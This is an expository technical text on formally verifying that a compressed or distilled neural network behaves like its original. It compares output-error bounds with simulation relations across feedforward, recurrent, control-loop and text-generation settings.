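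Emerge puts both programs' computations into one graph and groups intermediate results that it treats as equal into classes. It begins with the inputs and weights, and can recognize when one program stores a matrix as the transpose of the other's. Applying the same operation to equal inputs gives equal results, so it merges their classes. Where the programs use different operations, Emerge runs both and looks for intermediate results whose values match to within about 0.01. It then proposes a general rule that would explain the match, checks the rule and merges the classes. The programs count as equivalent once their outputs are in the same class.

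In effect, this builds a simulation relation in which matched intermediate results are equal, and nobody has to supply the correspondence. Verification took between 11 seconds for a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion. Emerge also found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones. Of the 86 rule instances it needed for five models, a solver verified 64. The other 22, mostly for attention and other fused operations, only passed randomized tests, so the result is not fully a proof. Emerge covers only the parts of a program that the test inputs exercise, which is why it missed two of the known bugs.

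The method scales because it doesn't analyze the states of individual neurons. If two programs feed equal values into the same layer, the results are equal whatever the layer does. This reasoning doesn't apply to lossy compression, because no rearrangement makes a rounded weight matrix equal to the original.

Loosening the rules to accept near-equality would not work either. Once two results are in the same class, Emerge may substitute one for the other anywhere and any number of times, which is safe only if they are exactly equal. Because near-equality is not transitive, a class could contain results that differ by much more than the tolerance, and later layers could multiply the error. The tolerance of 0.01 for matching inputs already carries this risk, since it would match a weight of 0.37 with its rounded version, 0.375. An approximate version would have to attach an error bound to every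 merge and carry it through each operation, as differential verification does. As it stands, Emerge could check that two programs run the same quantized model, but comparing that model with the original would require another method.

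## Whether an output bound can replace a simulation proof

Suppose someone has proved that $\|f(x) - f'(x)\| \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $X$. Engineers would like to conclude that they can put $f'$ in the place of $f$ without knowing how the hidden layers of the two networks are related. As a general rule this is false, but it holds under four premises:

- The surrounding system uses only the network's outputs.
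- The network keeps nothing from one call to the next.
- $X$ contains every input that the replacement will meet in use.
- The property that the engineers want tolerates an output error of $\varepsilon$.

To make the last premise precise, let $S(x)$ be the set of acceptable outputs for input $x$. The original network satisfies the property with slack $\varepsilon$ if $S(x)$ contains every output within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$, for every $x$ in $X$.

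In any call to the replacement, the input $x$ lies in $X$, so $f'(x)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$, and the slack ensures that $f'(x)$ is in $S(x)$. This proof applies to each call separately because the network keeps no state between calls. The surrounding system uses only the network's outputs, so no other difference between the two networks matters, and their hidden layers can differ in any way.

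### Which properties carry over

An output bound of $\varepsilon$ transfers exactly those properties of single outputs that the original network $f$ satisfies with slack $\varepsilon$. The slack is necessary because, if some output $y$ within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ is unacceptable at $x$, adding $y - f(x)$ to the output biases of $f$ gives a network that is ε-equivalent to $f$ but violates the property at $x$.

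Other properties compare outputs at two inputs, and both outputs can be off by $\varepsilon$. The table assumes that each output changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

| Property of the original | What follows for the replacement |
|---|---|
| The output never exceeds $c$ | It never exceeds $c + \varepsilon$ |
| The outputs at two given inputs differ by at most $c$ | They differ by at most $c + 2\varepsilon$ |
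| The top class wins by more than $2\varepsilon$ | The same class wins |
| The output never falls when a certain input rises | It never falls by more than $2\varepsilon$ |
| The output is exactly 0 at a certain input | It is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 there |
| The slope never exceeds $c$ | Nothing |

An output bound usually does not preserve exact properties. On $[0, 1]$, for example, $0.001x$ always rises and $0.001(1 - x)$ always falls, yet the two never differ by more than 0.001. If a credit-scoring network must never lower the score when income rises, the replacement would therefore need its own proof of that property. An output bound does not preserve slopes either, because a function can be very steep while staying within a narrow band, like the tent-shaped function that was only 0.01 high but had sides with a slope of 100.

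### When something else reads the hidden layers

Engineers sometimes attach components to a network's hidden layers. A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden activations, for example to flag unfamiliar inputs. An adapter is a small trained module that changes how the network behaves on a new task, often by modifying its hidden values. Engineers may also keep the hidden layers and retrain only the last layer.

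An output bound gives no protection in any of these cases, even with $\varepsilon = 0$. Swapping the hidden units of the earlier network $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ gives a copy $f'$ with the same outputs. A probe that raises an alarm when the first hidden unit exceeds 0.5 is triggered by $x > 0.5$ in the original but by $x < -0.5$ in the copy. An adapter that adds half of the first hidden unit to the output gives 1.5 at $x = 1$ in the original, but only 1 in the copy.

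Two networks with the same outputs can differ even more after retraining. Changing one output weight of $f$ from $-1$ to 1 turns it into $|x|$. The network $g(x) = \text{ReLU}(x + 1) - 1$ has the same outputs as $f$ on $[-1, 1]$, but its single hidden unit is linear there. Retraining its last layer can therefore produce only straight lines on that interval, and every straight line differs from $|x|$ by at least 0.5 somewhere on it.

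An output bound can be extended to cover whatever the surrounding system reads from the network. If a probe $p$ reads the original and a probe $p'$ reads the replacement, engineers can add both to the joined network and bound the difference between their readings. This relates the hidden layers only through those readings, which requires much less than pairing every unit. But it works only for probes that already exist. A research group that plans to keep probing and fine-tuning a network can't list its future readings, so it needs a tight relation between the hidden layers themselves. A simulation relation that lets paired units differ by more than their usual activations would be too loose to be useful for probing.

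### When the network has a memory

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden vector from each step to the next. In its simplest form it computes

$$h(t) = \sigma\bigl(W_{hh}\,h(t-1) + W_{hx}\,x(t) + b_h\bigr), \qquad y(t) = W_{hy}\,h(t) + b_y,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. A single step takes two inputs, the new item and the old hidden vector, so it is unclear what it would mean to give both networks the same input. Their hidden vectors may differ in length, and equal vectors may stand for different things.

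For example, suppose one network stores the running total $s$ of its inputs and outputs $s$, while another stores the negated total $s'$ and outputs $-s'$. They produce the same outputs on every input sequence. But if both start a step with a stored value of 1 and receive the input 0, one outputs 1 and the other outputs $-1$. A comparison of single steps therefore has to start the networks from states that satisfy $s' = -s$.

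Agreement on the first step isn't enough either. Suppose the replacement multiplies its stored total by 0.9 before adding each new input. If both totals start at zero, both networks output the first input exactly. But if every input is 1, the original outputs 50 after 50 steps, while the replacement outputs about 9.95.

Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020), in *DiffRNN*, extend differential verification to two recurrent networks that have the same structure and different weights. Both hidden vectors start at the same fixed value, so their difference $\delta$ starts at zero. Before the activation function, the difference at step $t$ is

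$$W'_{hh}\,\delta(t-1) + (W'_{hh} - W_{hh})\,h(t-1) + (W'_{hx} - W_{hx})\,x(t),$$

which is ReluDiff's rule with time steps in place of layers.

Common recurrent networks use the sigmoid and tanh activation functions, which need new rules because they are curved. For a fixed shift $d$, the difference $\sigma(a + d) - \sigma(a)$ is largest in size at $a = -d/2$, where $a$ and $a + d$ are centered on the sigmoid's steepest point, and shrinks on either side. The difference itself never decreases as $d$ increases. The tool can therefore find the extreme values by checking a few points, which gives 12 cases. For example, if $a$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and $d$ in $[-0.2, 0.2]$, the difference after the sigmoid is at most about 0.05 in size.

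LSTMs, recurrent networks that control their memory with gates, multiply activations, so there are too many cases to list. For these networks, DiffRNN estimates the bounds by numerical optimization and checks them with dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints. If dReal does not confirm a bound, DiffRNN widens it a little and tries again.

The experiments rounded weights from 32 to 16 bits. Each input region let either all inputs vary by 1% of their range or three randomly chosen inputs vary over their whole range. The table totals the results for both kinds of region and compares DiffRNN with POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks that was run on the original and rounded networks joined into one.

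| Recurrent networks | $\varepsilon$ | Problems | DiffRNN | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 steps, 128 units | 1 | 200 | 200 | 54 |
| Digits, 7 steps, 32 units | 1 | 200 | 157 | 15 |
| Digits, 14 steps, 8 units | 1 | 200 | 145 | 72 |
| Human activities, 3 or 11 steps | 2 | 600 | 598 | 478 |
| Human activities, LSTM, 3 or 11 steps | 0.1 | 600 | 600 | 0 |

DiffRNN failed on every problem for LSTMs that classify digits because the difference intervals became loose after two steps. Mohammadinejad and colleagues say it is limited to networks with one recurrent layer and about 20 steps. A pruned or 8-bit recurrent network would probably reach the limit sooner, since its weights change more.

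### Unrolling and forgetting

DiffRNN needs a pairing between the hidden units of the two networks, so it cannot be used on a recurrent student with a different number of hidden units. A verifier can instead treat a whole sequence as one call. Over a fixed number of steps $T$, a recurrent network computes the same function as a feedforward network with $T$ copies of its weights. If the device resets the memory after each sequence, nothing persists between calls, and the verifier can compare the final outputs without relating the memories. However, the networks to be verified become larger. With 5 inputs per step and 50 hidden units, 20 steps give 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units for each network. The proof also covers only the sequence lengths that the verifier has checked.

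If both networks forget old inputs, though, a fixed length can be enough for sequences of any length. Suppose that replacing a network's hidden vector from $T$ steps ago, by any other that it could hold, changes its current output by at most $C a^T$, where $a < 1$. Imagine resetting both memories $T$ steps ago. Each output moves by at most $C a^T$, and the unrolled proof bounds the difference between the reset networks by some $\varepsilon_T$. The true outputs therefore differ by at most

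$$\varepsilon_T + 2\,C a^T.$$

With $C = 1$, $a = 0.8$ and $T = 20$, forgetting adds only about 0.023. Each network needs its own proof that it forgets, but neither proof involves the other network. The method fails for a network that has to remember indefinitely, such as the running-total network.

### When outputs determine later inputs

A controller may keep no memory and still affect its own future inputs, because its commands change the state of the system that it controls. Engineers call this system the plant. Let $F$ give the next state of the plant from its current state and the command. Starting from the same state, the two controllers produce

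$$s(t+1) = F\bigl(s(t),\, f(s(t))\bigr), \qquad s'(t+1) = F\bigl(s'(t),\, f'(s'(t))\bigr).$$

Let $e(t) = \|s(t) - s'(t)\|$. Two constants describe how errors spread:

- $L$ limits how fast the original loop separates nearby states. If two states are a distance $d$ apart and $f$ controls both, they are at most $Ld$ apart one step later.
- $K$ limits the effect of a command. Changing the command by $u$ changes the next state by at most $Ku$.

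Now add and subtract $F(s', f(s'))$, the state that the original controller would produce from the replacement's current state:

$$
\begin{aligned}
e(t+1) &\le \bigl\|F(s, f(s)) - F(s', f(s'))\bigr\| + \bigl\|F(s', f(s')) - F(s', f'(s'))\bigr\|\\
&\le L\,e(t) + K\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second term compares the two networks on the same input $s'$, so an ordinary output bound is all that it needs. Since $e(0) = 0$, repeating the inequality gives

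$$e(t) \le K\varepsilon\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \ne 1), \qquad e(t) \le K\varepsilon\,t \quad (L = 1).$$

With $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound after 50 steps is about 11.6 if $L = 1.1$ and 0.5 if $L = 1$. If $L = 0.9$, it stays below 0.1 however long the system runs. A system can reach the bound for $L = 1.1$. One example is a plant that starts at zero and, at each step, multiplies its state by 1.1 and adds the command. A controller that always outputs 0 keeps the state at 0, while one that always outputs 0.01 brings it to about 11.6 after 50 steps.

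For $L = 0.9$, this argument is a simulation proof. The relation contains all pairs $(s, s')$ in which the original loop can reach $s$ and $s'$ is at most 0.1 away. Both systems start in the same state, so the relation holds at the start. Each step preserves it because $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1$, where the 0.01 comes from the output bound. The distilled controller and its teacher steer the same plant, and the states are that plant's positions and speeds, so nobody has to search for a correspondence between the networks' activations.

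The input region $X$ must include every state the replacement visits, even those the original never reached. In the example, $X$ must contain everything within 0.1 of the original's states, and the constants must hold there. With $L = 1.1$, no fixed distance is enough, because the bound keeps growing. If $X$ extends 1 beyond the original's states, the bound passes 1 at step 26, and the replacement may then be in a state where nobody has compared the two networks. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) addresses the same problem when replacing a network with simple linear models, each valid in one local region. It treats the output error as a bounded uncertainty and checks that the states the system can reach remain inside the region.

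### What experiments on control loops found

Habeeb and colleagues argue that ε-equivalence is the wrong notion for control loops, because the two controllers stop receiving the same input after the first step. They propose a stronger condition. Writing $M$ for their constant, to keep it apart from $L$ above, it requires

$$\|f(x) - f'(z)\| \le M\|x - z\| + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for all } x, z \in X.$$

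Setting $x = z$ in the stronger condition gives ε-equivalence. Conversely, if $f$ and $f'$ are ε-equivalent and $f$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the triangle inequality gives the stronger condition. So ε-equivalence only needs to be supplemented with a limit on how steep one of the networks is, and that network can be the original.

The check uses a joined network that takes two separate inputs and outputs both the distance between them and the distance between the two controllers' outputs. An existing star-set verifier then searches for a pair of inputs that violates the inequality. The experiments used five rocket-landing controllers that were trained separately and had two to six hidden layers, so the method had no neuron pairing to rely on. The method also settled eight pairs of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks in under a second each.

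For a linear plant with $s(t+1) = A\,s(t) + B\,u(t)$, they prove that after $k$ steps the states differ by at most

$$\|B\|\,\varepsilon\,\frac{1 - h^k}{1 - h}, \qquad h = \|A\| + \|B\|M \ne 1.$$

The rocket's state is its height and speed, which start at 60 and 40. With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, $h$ is 1.101 and the bound after 10 steps is 3.20. For a modified plant, $h$ is 0.901 and the bound is 1.31. The actual differences were always smaller than the bounds. But ten steps cover only a tiny part of the landing, since the rocket falls 0.04 per step at its starting speed. By step 100, the bound grows to roughly 30,000 for the first plant, while for the modified one it never exceeds 2.03.

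Much of the looseness comes from adding $\|A\|$ and $\|B\|M$, which assumes that the controller always pushes the plant in the worst direction. Consider the plant $s(t+1) = 1.1\,s(t) + u(t)$ with the controller $u = -0.3s$. The controller makes differences between states shrink by a factor of $L = 0.8$ at each step, so with a replacement for which $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the state never differs from the original by more than 0.05. The formula uses $h = 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4$ and gives a bound of over 500,000 after 50 steps. Analysing the original controller together with the plant would avoid this, but the calculation is harder.

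If the original loop stays at least $\alpha$ away from every unsafe state for $k$ steps, and the bound for those steps is below $\alpha$, the new loop is safe for those steps too. Habeeb and colleagues see this reuse of safety proofs as the purpose of their method, but acknowledge that such reuse needs tighter bounds.

An output bound is enough to prove stability when the original controller tolerates disturbances at least as large as the bound. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) replaces a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step with a fast ReLU network. The replacement behaves like the original with its commands altered by at most the output bound. If the original keeps the system stable when its commands are altered by up to $\hat\gamma$, the replacement also keeps it stable as long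 as the bound is no larger than $\hat\gamma$. A mixed-integer program computes the bound exactly. The original controller is not a neural network and has no hidden layers, so a proof that requires pairing hidden layers cannot be used here.

Their replacement also switches to a simple linear rule close to the target. Without this or a similar measure, a small output error can keep the system from settling exactly at the target. For example, the loop $s(t+1) = 0.9\,s(t)$ converges to 0, but with a constant command error of 0.01 it converges to 0.1. A guarantee that the system ends up within 0.1 of the target therefore still holds after the replacement, but a guarantee that it converges to the target may not. Schwan and colleagues also warn that proving steady progress towards the target inside a region does not establish stability if the state can leave that region.

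Sometimes no output bound is available. Misailovic and Mitra verify a control loop after replacing its perception model, which interprets sensor data, with a simple approximation. They consider it well beyond available techniques to formally prove how the approximation relates to the real model, so the loop with the real model remains unproved. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) avoids the need for an output bound by running both loops many times and comparing the distributions of their settling times. This compares the behaviour engineers care about and needs no limit on $L$, but the guarantee is statistical. Zenati (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems*, observes that most methods for certifying such loops prove that the system stays within limits but do not bound how far it can deviate from a reference loop.

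### Generating text

A language model also runs in a loop, since each token it generates becomes part of its next input. Models usually store intermediate results for the earlier text to save time, but they could recompute them from the text, so the text is the only state we need to compare.

Suppose that, after every possible text, the next-token probabilities $p$ and $q$ of the two models have a total variation distance of at most 0.001. The overlap between the two distributions is

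$$\sum_v \min\bigl(p(v), q(v)\bigr) = 1 - \text{TV}(p, q) \ge 0.999.$$

We can therefore imagine a way of drawing both tokens at once, called a coupling, in which each model keeps its own probabilities but the two draw the same token with probability at least 0.999. While the texts agree, the next draw agrees with at least that probability. After 1,000 tokens, the texts are identical with probability at least $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$. The total variation between the two distributions over whole texts is at most the probability that the coupled texts differ:

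$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

This is another simulation argument. The relation is that the texts so far are identical, and each step has a 0.1% chance of breaking it. After the first difference, the argument no longer constrains what the models write.

A bound of 0.63 is nearly useless for rare events. If the original produces a forbidden phrase once in a million texts, the bound allows the replacement to produce it in 63% of them. The per-token limit alone can't give a better bound. For example, suppose the original always picks the token A and the replacement picks B with probability 0.001 at every step. Then 63% of the replacement's 1,000-token texts contain a B, which the original never produces. To keep the difference between whole texts of this length below 0.01, the per-token distance has to be about 0.00001. At 0.02 per token, the bound reaches 0.64 after 50 tokens.

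The output bound does not by itself guarantee that the two networks' answers are equally good. Most differences between texts are harmless, and two good answers can share very few words, so a user who cares about the quality of answers would do better to define and test it directly.

### Decisions near a threshold

Small output errors matter most when the surrounding system turns a score into a decision. If a car brakes when a score exceeds 0.5, scores of 0.501 and 0.499 lead to different actions. The constant $K$ does not exist for such a system, because an arbitrarily small change in the score can change the next state by a fixed amount. The loop bound then does not hold, even if $L$ is below 1.

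The distilled ACAS Xu networks, whose scores stay within 0.05 of their teachers' on the tested regions, have the same weakness. By the margin argument, the bound guarantees the same advice only where the best score leads by more than 0.1. Where the lead is smaller, engineers can try to show that every piece of advice the replacement might give is acceptable. This requirement is weaker than agreement with the original but often more sensible, since close scores may mean that the options are about equally good.

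A replacement network whose outputs stay within a small bound of the original's can still fail over a sequence of decisions. For example, a vehicle may have an obstacle straight ahead, with the scores for turning left and turning right almost tied. The original always turns left. Small errors make the replacement alternate between left and right, so the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. Either turn would have avoided the obstacle if the vehicle had kept to it. Proving that the replacement is safe therefore requires tracking the vehicle's state over the whole manoeuvre.

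### The case for each kind of proof

The best argument for relying on outputs is that simulation was only a means of establishing correct observable behavior. A suitable relation exists whenever the outputs agree closely enough, so requiring one adds no assurance about the outputs. Requiring a simple relation would reject good replacements whose hidden units work differently. In the control loops and in text generation, the useful relation concerned the plant or the text, which both networks share. For a feedforward student that classifies separate images, a proof about its hidden layers would give users no further information about the answers they will receive.

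A simulation proof is easier to update, however, because its step conditions are local. If engineers retrain layer 4 of a ten-layer replacement, they only have to check that the new layer still takes pairs in $R_3$ to pairs in $R_4$. The other nine checks remain valid. With a bound on the whole network, they would have to repeat the whole comparison, or bound the effect of the update separately and add the two errors.

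A simulation relation can also be reused for many controllers and specifications, whereas an output bound applies only to the two controllers it compares. *Transfer Learning for Control Systems* (2024) uses neural networks to represent simulation relations between two controlled systems, which guarantee that the systems' outputs stay close over time. Engineers can then transfer any controller and its proof of correctness from one system to the other, whatever specification the controller was built to meet.

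The advantage of a simulation proof that is hardest to replace is that it holds for unlimited time. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, point out that a safety-critical system controlled by a neural network has to remain safe for as long as it operates, so a proof for a fixed number of steps isn't enough. A simulation proof shows that each step preserves the relation, so it covers any number of steps.

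These advantages depend on having a relation that is both simple and tight, and usually no such relation is known for the hidden layers of a distilled network. This matters little if the hidden values are discarded after each call, but it is a serious problem for a recurrent student whose memory never fades. Unrolling covers only finite lengths, and it may not be possible to determine what the network has stored from the plant or the text. A proof by induction over all lengths then needs a simulation relation, which is a statement about the two memories that carries over from each step to the next.
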